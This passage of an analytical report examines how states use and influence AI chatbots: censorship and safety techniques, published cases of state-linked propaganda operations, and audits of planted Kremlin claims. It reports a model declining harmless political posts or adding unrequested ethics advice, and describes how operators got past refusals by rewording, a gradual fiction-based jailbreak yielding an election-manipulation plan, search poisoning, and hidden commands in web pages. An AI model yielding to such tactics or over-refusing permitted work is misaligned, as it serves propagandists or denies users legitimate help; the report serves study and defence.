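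Ball and Hackemann accept that the methods used to enforce political restrictions are also needed to prevent real harm. They oppose stopping alignment research because criminals and terrorists could use unprotected models, and they cite reported suicides linked to chatbots with missing or faulty safeguards. They also discuss an opposing view in which jailbreaks are a kind of "freedom insurance", like software for getting around internet censorship. But a technique that gets a dissident an honest account of a massacre may also get someone else help with a weapon.

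Some techniques suit safety better than censorship, or vice versa. An open refusal works well for safety, because it does no harm for a would-be bomb-maker to know that the chatbot is withholding instructions. It works less well for censorship, because users learn that there is something to look for. Reframing suits censors better, since it can hide an event from people who have never heard of it. Safety teams have little use for confident false answers, which would mislead people who asked for innocent reasons.

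Removing material on a topic from the training data should work better for specialist technical knowledge, which appears in fewer places, than for a famous massacre. But a censor could use the same method to remove knowledge of a little-known local protest. Filters suit technical and political restrictions equally well, because the operator only has to change what they detect.

Ball and Hackemann recommend independent tests of what models suppress and enough competition for users to switch models. They admit that disclosure laws won't help when the government is the censor, so they want tests that work without the developer's cooperation. Such tests would need to check answers against known facts, because counting refusals would make the newer Qwen models look more open than the oldest one.

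Training for honesty is the clearest example of a safety method that weakens censorship. Casademunt and colleagues trained censored Qwen models on examples of honesty unrelated to Chinese politics, and the models then gave more truthful answers about censored subjects. A developer that wanted a model to be honest in general but misleading about certain events might therefore have to counteract its own honesty training.

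## Have states steered foreign chatbots into producing propaganda?

People working for or linked to several governments have used American chatbots to write and organise propaganda. In most known cases, they asked for what they wanted without using a jailbreak. Nearly all the evidence comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which look for misuse of their own services, ban the accounts responsible and publish selected cases. Seven cases they published in 2026 include enough detail to compare who was asking, how the model responded and how far the results spread.

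### A campaign against a Japanese politician

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025, the user asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia and soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. Among other things, the user proposed posting hostile comments about her, accusing her of far-right leanings, and emailing complaints to Japanese politicians from fake accounts in the names of foreign residents. ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan.

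At the end of the month, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on a campaign with nearly the same outline. OpenAI concluded that the operation had gone ahead without its model. A hashtag named in the report had begun to appear on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv, alongside memes that didn't seem to come from OpenAI's models. The YouTube videos that OpenAI found had single-digit views, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108 views. According to the user, platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days.

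The user's other reports described a much larger effort against dissidents and foreign critics, with 300 operators in one province. They also mentioned trials of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, Chinese models that a police force can run on its own computers. OpenAI could not verify this, but if it is true, a refusal by ChatGPT would hinder such a team very little. ChatGPT had refused to plan a campaign for the programme, but it did edit periodic reports on these operations.

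### Russian work in Latin America, Africa and Moldova

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, covers a Russian and an Iranian operation that hid behind invented organisations and journalists. The Russian operation mainly sought to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the operators ran a fake research centre whose local staff apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The operators also had ChatGPT write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of their false claims spread far enough to prompt official denials.

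Their most successful hoax began in Peru. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators claimed to have impersonated a regional education authority and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Many Ukrainian nationalists admire Bandera, but his movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one school held such an event. After a Polish outlet picked up the story, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring Bandera's supporters from entering the country.

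The chatbot may have contributed little to the hoax. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) relays OpenAI's finding that the Russians mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors and seldom to create campaign material. They also took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

OpenAI did not attribute the operation to a group, but found signs of a connection to Politology, reportedly a successor to the influence business of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) links Politology to an operation in the Central African Republic as well, and cites an assessment that Russia's foreign intelligence service took control of the organisation in late 2023.

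In Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking user gave Claude topics and talking points, and Claude turned them into scripts and posts for a local station, Radio Lengo Songo, which broadcast the material daily. The user told Claude to include pro-Russian and anti-French messages and to avoid formatting that gives away AI-written text. Claude also drafted staff contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent".

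Anthropic banned four more accounts whose users supplied material to Russian state media. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova had Claude turn local news, polls and opposition posts into Russian-language articles, and spread fabricated claims about President Maia Sandu before Moldova's parliamentary election of September 2025. An employee of a state-owned outlet used Claude to write captions, headlines and voiceovers for live television, and Anthropic confirmed that at least one item aired. Much of this was open propaganda under a state outlet's own name, but there was also a covert chain of outlets that repeated the same story until it seemed to have several independent sources.

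### Iranian institutions, invented journalists and the UAE

The three Iranian accounts in Anthropic's report belonged to people working in or for state propaganda bodies, including an organisation under the culture ministry and an office run from a seminary in Mashhad. They had Claude write manuals, design fake personas and turn official intelligence bulletins into content in six languages. During the 2026 war with the United States and Israel, one of the operations attributed false claims to American research institutes, including RAND. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so the users hid their location with VPNs and registered with foreign phone numbers, but they named their institutions and job titles in their conversations with Claude.

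The Iranian operation described in OpenAI's October report used seven invented journalists. Its operators had ChatGPT polish long articles about the war and draft pitches to editors, and they placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. NBC News, cited by NPR, found that one of the outlets, the London-based Middle East Monitor, had published at least 21 of them. OpenAI thought the activity looked like the work of a firm for hire but couldn't identify the firm, so there is no proof that the Iranian state ordered it.

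Anthropic linked another account with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates. Its user ran Claude on a private platform as a persona called "Deadshot", with a permanent instruction file describing a campaign to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, worldwide. The operation controlled about 300 fake influencer accounts and a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one. It also compiled files on 18 members of the European Parliament and on United Nations experts who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan's war.

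The user had Claude write testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council and told it not to mention the UAE in either speech. In a summary of trends, Anthropic describes ghost-written testimony delivered at a live session, but in the case study it says it could not confirm whether any testimony reached its audience. The case study's account is safer to rely on because it claims less.

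### What operators did when a model objected

Few of the published cases record an objection from the model. In the Central African case, the operator had Claude score employees' articles and recommend whom to dismiss. When Claude pointed out that the scoring gave weight to politics, the operator relabelled those criteria in neutral terms and carried on.

The same operator asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator switched to claims from anonymous sources. Anthropic does not say whether the new version still identified anyone, so the refusal may have protected these people or only changed who appeared to be accusing them.

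In the Russian state media case, Claude marked certain claims as unverified. The user told it to drop the caveats and present everything as confirmed. The user did not need to disguise this request, which removed the only thing that might have warned a reader.

The Chinese user took the campaign against Takaichi elsewhere, and other operators also use more than one company's models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that an operation Anthropic exposed was linked to an actor whose accounts OpenAI had banned the year before. A company can therefore protect its own service without stopping the operation.

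The clearest example of softened wording comes from a commercial operation. A user linked to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, used Claude to build a system for manipulating elections in Malaysia. The system managed about a thousand fake X accounts and a fake news site, and the user also requested a million artificial views for the prime minister's account. Claude refused or partly refused several requests, including one for a dossier it had identified as political defamation. The user then negotiated milder wording and kept working towards the same system.

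The company tried to win a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, but Anthropic found no evidence that it succeeded. A government may have been the intended customer without directing any of the work, so the case doesn't count as state action.

### How many cases involved a jailbreak?

The people behind each of the seven operations used a foreign model. Adversarial prompting between states also requires that a state direct the operation and that someone write text to overcome a restriction, and the operations differ on these two conditions.

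| Operation | Who was behind it | Model's response | Text written to overcome a restriction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign against Takaichi | User linked to Chinese law enforcement | Refused to help plan it | No, the user went elsewhere |
| Latin America | Russian operators, possibly Politology | No known refusal | No sign of it |
| Invented journalists | Iranian operators, probably for hire | No known refusal | No sign of it |
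| Central African Republic | Russian state, according to Anthropic | Refused one request and questioned another | Yes, mildly |
| Russian state media | Staff and contractors of state outlets | Marked claims as unverified | Borderline |
| Iranian propaganda bodies | State institutions | No known refusal | No sign of it |
| Muslim Brotherhood campaign | UAE officials, according to Anthropic | No known refusal | No sign of it |

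Only the Central African case meets all three conditions, and only weakly. Claude had questioned the political scoring but not refused to do it, and the result was a staff assessment rather than propaganda. The case of the order to drop caveats is borderline because a caveat is a very mild restriction and the user removed it with a plain instruction. The other five cases are ordinary misuse or, in the Chinese case, an attempt at it. None of the seven cases includes a documented jailbreak that got a model to write propaganda it had first refused to write.

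Anthropic's report describes a clearer jailbreak by someone linked to a state, but its purpose was surveillance, not propaganda. A person at a Chinese police academy asked Claude for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the Chinese authorities' term for suppressing unrest. Claude refused at first, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for measures such as coercive questioning and close monitoring. Anthropic doesn't describe how the new prompts differed from the first, so it's unclear whether the user had to disguise the request or only repeat it.

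Operators may rarely need jailbreaks because their requests look like normal work. Newsrooms translate articles, shorten headlines and match a house style every day, and a request for one of these tasks doesn't easily show who will publish the result. In Hall's tests, requests for routine work succeeded where direct requests often failed.

### What the companies can see

The count of jailbreaks depends on what two companies noticed and chose to publish. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel, not as typical misuse. A skilled operator whose jailbreak went undetected would not appear in either company's reports. But a user who keeps rewording a refused request probably looks more suspicious than one who asks for a translation, so the companies may catch jailbreakers more often than they catch ordinary propagandists.

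Careless operators are easier to catch. The Iranian users told Claude where they worked, and the Russians in Latin America described their operation to ChatGPT in detail because they wanted help with their reports. More careful teams may use the same services without revealing so much, or run open-weight models that no company monitors.

The companies also cannot track most material once it leaves their service, so they rely on public sources and other firms to learn where it went. They need outside help even to find some operations. Anthropic found the Central African account after a tip from investigators at All Eyes on Wagner, and a Kenyan one after a tip from OpenAI.

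Publishing these cases also serves the companies' interests, because it makes them look vigilant. OpenAI had a more direct stake in its June 2026 report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*. The report describes accounts, probably from China, that generated comments and images blaming AI data centres for higher electricity bills. OpenAI depends on such data centres and would like the public to accept them. The finding may still be true, but outsiders can't inspect the account records behind it.

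Some cases have independent support. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* exposed the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel that users in Russia promoted with ChatGPT. *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, confirms that the institute's website listed at least three of the Council's current or former experts, none of whom had heard of it.

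### How readily do models write propaganda?

A test that sends the same requests to many models doesn't depend on what the companies happen to notice. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) takes real claims from a system that collects about a million articles and posts a week from outlets and accounts linked to Russia, China and Iran. Each week it samples 50 claims that would be very harmful if false and widely believed. The scores exclude claims that a fact-check found to be true.

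The researchers asked 17 models from eight developers to write content promoting each claim. They used four wordings, ranging from a bare request for a social media post to one that cast the model as a news influencer or campaigner. No prompt mentioned where the claim came from or whether it was true. Another model then judged whether each answer repeated the claim at full strength, made it worse, weakened it or left it out. A model's integrity score is the share of its answers that weakened the claim or left it out.

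Scores ranged from 9.3 per cent for Ministral 14B, a small open-weight model from the French company Mistral, to 91.0 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5. Mistral's models often made the propaganda worse. One added an accusation about "turning deadly pathogens into weapons" that was not in the original claim.

The plain request worked best across the models, so an operator usually doesn't need an elaborate disguise. This fits the published cases, in which operators mostly asked plainly. But the test used only four fixed wordings, so it is weak evidence of how well the models resist jailbreaks.

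A model can score well either by recognising propaganda or by avoiding politics. To tell these apart, Quelle and colleagues also asked the models for posts about 50 harmless political facts, such as France hosting the 2024 Olympics, and 50 well-supported claims critical of China. The table shows how often selected models fulfilled each kind of request.

| Model | State propaganda claims (%) | Harmless political facts (%) | Claims critical of China (%) |
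|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9 | 70 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13 | 70 | 83 |
| Kimi K3 | 25 | 88 | 24 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 34 | 96 | 78 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44 | 95 | 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67 | 96 | 18 |
| GLM 5.2 | 76 | 99 | 92 |
| Ministral 14B | 91 | 96 | 98 |

Quelle and colleagues conclude that many of the safer models achieved their scores by "staying out of political content production altogether", but their figures support a weaker claim. Claude Haiku failed to deliver 30 per cent of the harmless posts, which is a problem for anyone with an honest reason to write about politics. It still wrote most of them, though, and was far more willing to promote a harmless fact than a propaganda claim. Some of its failures were posts that it did write, but with unrequested advice on journalism ethics that the judge counted as weakening the message.

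Kimi K3 looks safe partly because it avoids criticism of China. It promoted only 24 per cent of the China-critical claims, and the company's filter blocked 55 of the 200 prompts containing them before the model could answer. DeepSeek V4 Flash promoted two-thirds of the propaganda claims but only 18 per cent of those critical of China. A government would have trouble using these models to spread anti-Chinese material, but Russia or Iran would find DeepSeek quite helpful.

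The benchmark measures whether a model will write the material and does not test whether it would persuade anyone. All the prompts were in English, and Quelle and colleagues expect models to comply more often in other languages. The claims need not be false. The fact-checks labelled some misleading or unverifiable, and a campaigner with no government ties might make the same claims sincerely.

### Jailbreaking an older Claude model

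*Claude will tell you how to manipulate an election* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes an October 2026 experiment in which a journalist for Transformer, a publication about AI, fully jailbroke Claude Opus 4.6. The conversation ran to nearly 50,000 words over several days. It began with an invented history of a technologically advanced Iceland, moved on to fiction about foreign powers interfering in modern elections, and ended with an 11-page plan for discouraging Americans from voting in the 2026 midterms.

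The plan proposed 135 fake TikTok personas and another 3,000 accounts to post up to 9,000 comments a day. It named three target cities and included sample posts, along with estimates of the staff needed and the risk of being caught. After an anonymous source showed it the method, Transformer got a similar result on a second account, so the method worked in more than one conversation.

This was a jailbreak, since Anthropic forbids using Claude for deceptive political campaigns. A journalist ran it to expose a weakness, so it was not competition between states. Opus 4.6 had resisted every direct request in Hall's tests, but here the journalist approached the subject gradually and through fiction.

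Anthropic reports that two of its other models responded appropriately in most of its own simulated influence operations, which also unfold over many messages: Sonnet 4.6 in 90 per cent and Opus 4.7 in 94 per cent. These figures don't cover Opus 4.6, which paying customers could still use when Transformer tested it, and an operator who can choose among models will choose the one with the weakest safeguards.

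Anyone who followed the plan would also have had to create more than 3,000 convincing accounts and keep them running without TikTok noticing, and nobody tested Claude's estimate of the chance of detection. The operators that OpenAI and Anthropic caught usually had a strategy but mostly lacked an audience.

### Why most operations reached few people

Both companies measure an operation's spread on the Breakout Scale, a scale from 1 to 6 published by the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. In Category 1, the material stays within one community on one platform. In Category 2, it may appear on several platforms, but there is no sign that anyone outside the operation's network picked it up. In Category 3, it reaches several communities on several platforms, and in Category 4, it reaches mainstream media.

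OpenAI put the Russian operation in Latin America in Category 5, the highest rating it had given any operation until then, because a politician publicly responded to it. The articles by Iran's invented journalists reached Category 4, as did the Central African operation. Anthropic placed the Iranian institutions and the UAE's campaign in Category 3, and the Malaysian system in Category 2. None reached Category 6.

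The scale records where material appeared, not how many people saw or believed it. One Russian operation in OpenAI's February report placed articles by a fake academic on African news sites and scored at the low end of Category 4, although its Facebook pages had few followers. The pro-war Russian network Rybar may well have had a larger audience, since its main Telegram channel has 1.4 million subscribers, but it scored only Category 3 because no mainstream outlet picked up its material. The Central African rating also reflects control of a radio station as much as success in fooling outside journalists, since All Eyes on Wagner found that Wagner had created the station.

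Fake accounts rarely attract readers, even when a model writes a lot of text for them. A French advertising agency published at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites with Claude's help, and most of them drew little visible response. The Chinese user reported that one unit had made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of them (under 0.3 per cent) got over 300 shares or comments.

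In the Rybar case, one prompt produced seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The tweet posted by an account with more than 600,000 followers got over 150,000 views, while the one posted by an account with 827 followers got 57. Because both tweets came from the same prompt, the difference in views was most likely due to the size of the accounts' followings.

Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, had already argued in 2024 that generating content doesn't help an operation that has no credible way to put it in front of people (Michigan Public, 2024). At that time, none of the first five operations that OpenAI exposed had scored above Category 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024).

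The higher ratings in 2026 don't prove that AI has made propaganda more effective, because the companies choose which cases to publish. But they do fit a pattern OpenAI sees across the 30 operations it has exposed. Operations that get into real news outlets tend to spread further than those that rely on fake accounts. Some operators now put most of their effort into looking respectable. The International Burke Institute filled its website with stolen scholarship (34 of the 36 articles OpenAI checked were copies) and used ChatGPT only for the posts that advertised it.

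A chatbot can help with this kind of distribution by making a foreign writer sound like a native speaker. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the Iranian articles read authentically enough for legitimate outlets to publish them, which an Iranian operation would have struggled to achieve a few years ago. On his account, ChatGPT mainly contributed good English, which almost anyone can get from it by asking.

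## Can a state plant text that foreign chatbots will repeat or obey?

A state can get foreign chatbots to repeat planted claims, mainly about subjects that reliable news outlets barely cover. Laboratory tests also show that models sometimes obey commands hidden in the pages they read. The studies of Russian material discussed below concern planted claims, not hidden commands.

### Three routes into an answer

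Suppose a government wants foreign chatbots to say that an epidemic began in a neighbouring country. It could try to get the story into their training data by publishing it on many websites. A developer's crawler (a program that copies web pages in bulk) collects some of those pages. The developer filters the collection, removes duplicates and trains a model on what remains. If enough of the story gets through, the model may repeat it months later without naming a source. The government controls neither the filtering nor the timing, but the developer will struggle to remove the claim once the model has learned it.

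A state can plant text more quickly through live search. When a user asks where the epidemic began, the chatbot sends a query to a search engine, reads a few of the pages that come back and writes an answer from them. The government only has to get its page among those few. The Cipher Brief's *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation* describes a Chinese state television investigation for which researchers flooded the web with fake reviews of the Apollo-9, a fitness tracker that did not exist. Chatbots were recommending it within hours. Tools for doing this are sold openly in China for roughly $520 to $4,765 per three months.

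The government could also hide a command in its page, telling any AI model that reads it to blame the neighbour and ignore other sources. The chatbot still finds the page through search, but the story no longer has to look credible, because the attack depends on the model following the command. Only this third method is prompt injection, while the other two are planted content.

Some evidence suggests that state media influence foreign models through training. Hendrix (2026), in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, describes an article in *Nature* on how state control of the media affects models' answers, focusing on China. *State Media Influences LLM Responses* summarises research in which popular models had adopted the biases of governments that control information, especially when answering in those countries' languages. This can happen without a plan to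 influence AI, because state media write for their own public and foreign crawlers copy the articles along with other web pages.

### What is the Pravda network for?

The Pravda network, the group of pro-Russian fake news sites that Hanhijärvi describes, produces little or no original content. According to Sadeghi's *AI and Data Voids* (2025), it republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers in tens of thousands of articles a week. CheckFirst's *Noise Without Effect* (2026) examined a campaign against Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, and found that the network's French-language articles drew on sources such as the EU-sanctioned television channel Izvestia and the Telegram network Rybar.

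Sadeghi, who works for NewsGuard, states as fact that the network aims to dominate search engines and infect AI models rather than reach human readers. The evidence is indirect. The network's huge output, which few people read, fits this theory, but it would also fit an attempt to get sanctioned material past European blocks, or a contractor trying to impress its client with large numbers. *Exposing Pravda* (Châtelet, 2025) investigated the network's use of Wikipedia as well as chatbots, and many people read Wikipedia, so the network may also be trying to reach human readers.

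Sadeghi's best evidence is a remark by John Mark Dougan, whom she calls a Kremlin propagandist. At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, he said that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". This shows that at least one propagandist had the idea, but Sadeghi doesn't say that Dougan helps run the Pravda network, so his remark is weak evidence of what its operators want.

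### Rates from 5 to 71 per cent

The network became famous when NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated its false claims 33 per cent of the time (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025, *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*). A month later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*) put 13 prompts to four chatbots from two countries. Of the 416 answers they collected, 21 (5 per cent) supported a false claim.

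The British think tank Demos studied the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights organisation that Yevgeny Prigozhin founded in 2021 and that the United States and the EU have sanctioned. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that the researchers took 50 claims from ten of the foundation's articles and wrote prompts about them in English, German and French. One claim was that President Zelensky's cryptocurrency mining was draining Ukraine's power grid. Miller, who led the research, counts 3,000 responses from five models (*AI Manipulation*, 2026). In 16.6 per cent of them, the model endorsed the foundation's claims or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate.

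The Global Disinformation Index, which assesses the risk of disinformation on news sites, reported the highest rates in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). It asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large only about data voids, topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets hardly mention. Claude repeated a false or contested claim in 70 per cent of its 128 answers, and Mistral in 71 per cent.

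The largest audit, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026), came out in December 2026 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. An automated system wrote 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from news reports about Ukraine, put them to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 responses. On questions about narratives that the Kremlin was pushing, fewer than 10 per cent of answers aligned with those narratives. The rate was lower still for ordinary questions about Ukraine.

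| Study | Questions about | Answers | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | False claims from the Pravda network | From ten chatbots | Repeating the claim | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Kremlin claims, some widely debunked and some obscure | 416 from four chatbots | Confirming the claim | 5% |
| Miller, for Demos | 50 claims from one sanctioned organisation | 3,000 from five models | Endorsing the claim or treating it as legitimate | 16.6% |
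| GDI | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | 128 from each of two models | Repeating the claim, even with a warning | 70% and 71% |
| Greene and Shapiro | Narratives that the Kremlin was pushing | Part of nearly 90,000 from five models | Agreeing with the narrative | Under 10% |

### How one chatbot can score 70 per cent or 3 per cent

Much of the gap could arise even if every study tested the same chatbot. Imagine 1,000 questions, each about a different false claim that a state has planted. Reliable outlets have debunked 900 of the claims and never mentioned the other 100.

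| | Obscure claims | Debunked claims | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Answers that repeat the claim | 70 | 90 | 160 |
| Answers that state it as fact | 20 | 9 | 29 |

Auditors can correctly calculate very different rates depending on which questions they ask and how they count the answers. One who asks only about the obscure claims and counts every repetition reports 70 per cent. Another uses the same answers but counts only claims stated as fact, and reports 20 per cent. A third divides the claims stated as fact by all repetitions (20 out of 70) and reports 29 per cent. A fourth asks all 1,000 questions, counts claims stated as fact, and reports 2.9 per cent.

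GDI's headline figure counts an answer as a repetition even if the model goes on to rebut the claim. The brief also reports how each model treated the claims it repeated, as a share of those repetitions. Converted into shares of all 128 answers, the results are roughly these:

| What the model did with the claim | Claude Sonnet 5 (%) | Mistral Large (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Did not repeat it | 30 | 29 |
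| Repeated it and flagged or contradicted it | 42 | 14 |
| Repeated it without comment | 8 | 23 |
| Presented it as true | 20 | 34 |

Both models have a headline rate of about 70 per cent, but for the most dangerous kind of answer alone, the rates are 20 and 34 per cent. These are still well above Greene and Shapiro's figure. The choice of topics probably explains most of the remaining gap, though the models, dates and scoring also differed. GDI's sample may also be narrower than it looks. The testers asked one question eight times, and if they did the same with the rest, the 128 answers came from only 16 questions.

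Repeating a question matters because a chatbot's answers vary. GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken control of the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not, and got eight differently worded answers. Some said there was no evidence of this, some reported it as a Russian claim, and others presented it as fact, so a user who asks once could get any of the three.

Demos put 30.9 per cent of responses in a middle category, where the model discussed the topic without warning that the source was sanctioned. Together with the 16.6 per cent, these make up nearly half of responses, but a response without that warning can still be accurate. The result is also harder to apply to the products people use because of which models were tested. OpenAI told Euronews that the model Demos tested had since been retired and was available only to developers. Mistral distinguished the raw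 model that Demos tested from its finished assistant.

Another dispute over NewsGuard's 33 per cent is whether it includes answers that rebutted the claims. Sadeghi writes that the chatbots repeated the claims "as fact", but Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard mixed such answers with ones that flagged the claim as disinformation. They also object that NewsGuard published neither its full list of prompts nor its scoring rules. Without these, outsiders can't tell who is right.

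Some studies instead count how often chatbots cite state-linked sources. AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), an American think tank, found state-aligned propaganda in 57 per cent of responses. FDD (2026) covered state media in general, including outlets from Qatar and Turkey, which are free to read, while many Western newspapers charge readers or block AI crawlers. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) found content attributed to the Russian state in 18 per cent of responses to 300 queries in five languages.

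A chatbot can cite a propaganda site without repeating its claims. In the test by Alyukov and colleagues, 34 answers cited the Pravda network, but only four used it to support a false claim. GDI found that one of Claude's two ways of searching the web left no citations, so counting links can also miss influence. It therefore makes sense to score citations separately from what the answers say. *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) gives separate scores for agreement with propaganda, Kremlin views presented without correction, and citations of propaganda outlets. No model was best on all three. Gemini did not cite Kremlin domains, Claude almost always corrected Kremlin views, and ChatGPT rarely agreed with them.

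Greene and Shapiro have the strongest evidence about the overall risk because they asked many questions and others can repeat their method. Like NewsGuard, they have something to promote, since they call for organisations to support tools such as theirs. A low average can also hide a few topics on which the models do badly, and a propagandist would look for those topics.

### Manipulation or missing information?

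Alyukov and colleagues argue that data voids explain the failures better than deliberate "grooming" of AI models. All 34 chatbot answers in their study that cited the Pravda network came from narrow prompts that matched the network's stories, and none came from prompts about widely debunked claims. The researchers would have expected the network's sites to appear in answers to all kinds of prompts if it had corrupted the models generally.

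This is good evidence against general corruption through training data, but weaker evidence against deliberate planting, because a state that wanted to plant a claim would do best where nobody else had written about it. A state can also create such a gap by inventing an event. Mainstream outlets had no reports on the capture of Volnoye because it never happened. Russian state media also announced the death in Ukraine of a Danish fighter pilot named Jepp Hansen. Denmark denied having any such instructor, but according to Sadeghi, several chatbots repeated the story as fact. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that someone may create data voids artificially.

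Gaps are also larger in some languages. Sadeghi points to tests in which chatbots were particularly likely to cite Pravda articles in Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian. English-language audits may therefore understate the problem for smaller countries, including several near Russia.

GDI tested blocking the offending websites, with discouraging results. With a list of 191 sites blocked, those sites appeared in Claude's search results for only one of 34 matched answers, down from 30. Yet the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly differed between the two conditions (10 and 13 of 34), and the sample was too small to show whether the list affected agreement. Sadeghi offers a likely reason: after some chatbots stopped citing Pravda domains, they repeated the same stories from other unreliable sites.

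Some of the evidence that propagandists designed their pages for AI is also doubtful. Miller reports that 98 per cent of the Foundation to Battle Injustice's audited pages gave AI crawlers unlimited permission to extract text. flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, a hostile blog post, points out that a standard WordPress plugin adds the tag that Demos treated as a strong sign of targeting, and that Demos's own page announcing the report has the same tag. It also criticises Demos for not establishing whether the models found the claims through search or learned them in training. These objections weaken the claim that Russian engineering caused the 16.6 per cent result, though they don't change the result itself.

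*AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) describes how NPR and NewsGuard tested chatbots and search engines with false narratives from Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots debunked most of the narratives and were less likely than the search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. A state that plants text for live search may therefore get more from those summaries, which people see without choosing to use a chatbot.

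### "Project 2026"

Leaked plans from the Social Design Agency (SDA), a Moscow company under American, British and EU sanctions, are much better evidence of intent than the Pravda network's output. For Bloomberg, Baker and Bengani (2026) reviewed 73 files dated between May 2023 and April 2026. Their article, *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show*, describes a programme its operators called Project 2026, which would use Wikipedia-style reference sites, media outlets and fake think tanks to shape what people and chatbots learn about politics.

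A planning document on Germany, dated 15 January, stated that 200,000 web pages already existed. It set a target of editing 100 articles a month for search engines and using edited articles to "train" six AI platforms a month. The meaning of "train" is unclear. An outside company can't retrain ChatGPT, so the word may refer to publishing articles for crawlers to collect, or to pasting them into conversations in the hope that the model would learn from them. Project 2026 also included "narrative injection", which meant placing 2,000 messages on social media and was unrelated to prompt injection.

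For Armenia, the agency proposed a copy of Wikipedia that would include invented crimes by a leading politician. Editors would watch which pages attracted readers and add their own material to them. Bloomberg found three sites, registered in January, that contained copied Wikipedia pages. Their provider suspended them on 9 June, two days after an election that Pashinyan won decisively. A lawyer at the Wikimedia Foundation, which supports Wikipedia, doubted that such copies could last, because they need many editors to stay up to date.

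The files are probably genuine. Most carry no SDA logo, but European officials and researchers judged them authentic from their content and their resemblance to earlier leaks. Bloomberg also used internet address records to confirm that 42 websites shown in the operation's screenshots existed. The Fact Investigation Platform, an Armenian outlet, had reported on some of the documents first. An account of its findings, armenia.co.il's *Kremlin hybrid campaigns against Armenia and European countries*, states that the files most likely came from a hack. Whoever took them may have released only a selection. VSquare describes SDA documents that Delfi Estonia obtained, which may or may not be the same files.

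The link to the Russian state is unusually strong. A Kremlin official, Sofia Zakharova, discusses funding and approvals in the chats. According to JAMnews' *Leak reveals secret documents on Russia's hybrid attacks against Armenia*, the agency works under Sergei Kiriyenko, the Kremlin's first deputy chief of staff. But the documents are mostly plans and progress reports, and contractors have reason to exaggerate. Nothing in Bloomberg's account shows that the agency changed a chatbot's answers.

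The Cipher Brief's article makes the plan sound more explicit than it is. It presents the goal of creating "an alternative information ecosystem" as a quotation from the leaked documents, but in Bloomberg's report the phrase is the journalists' own description.

The same article refers to Ukraine's "AI-enabled counter-operations" alongside the Russian plans, as if both sides were planting text for chatbots. It describes the Ukrainian work only as unnamed "actors" using AI to monitor Russian activity and document evidence, and it names no operation, organisation or source. Neither activity involves planting text, so the article provides no evidence that Ukraine has tried to manipulate foreign models.

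### Who hides instructions for AI?

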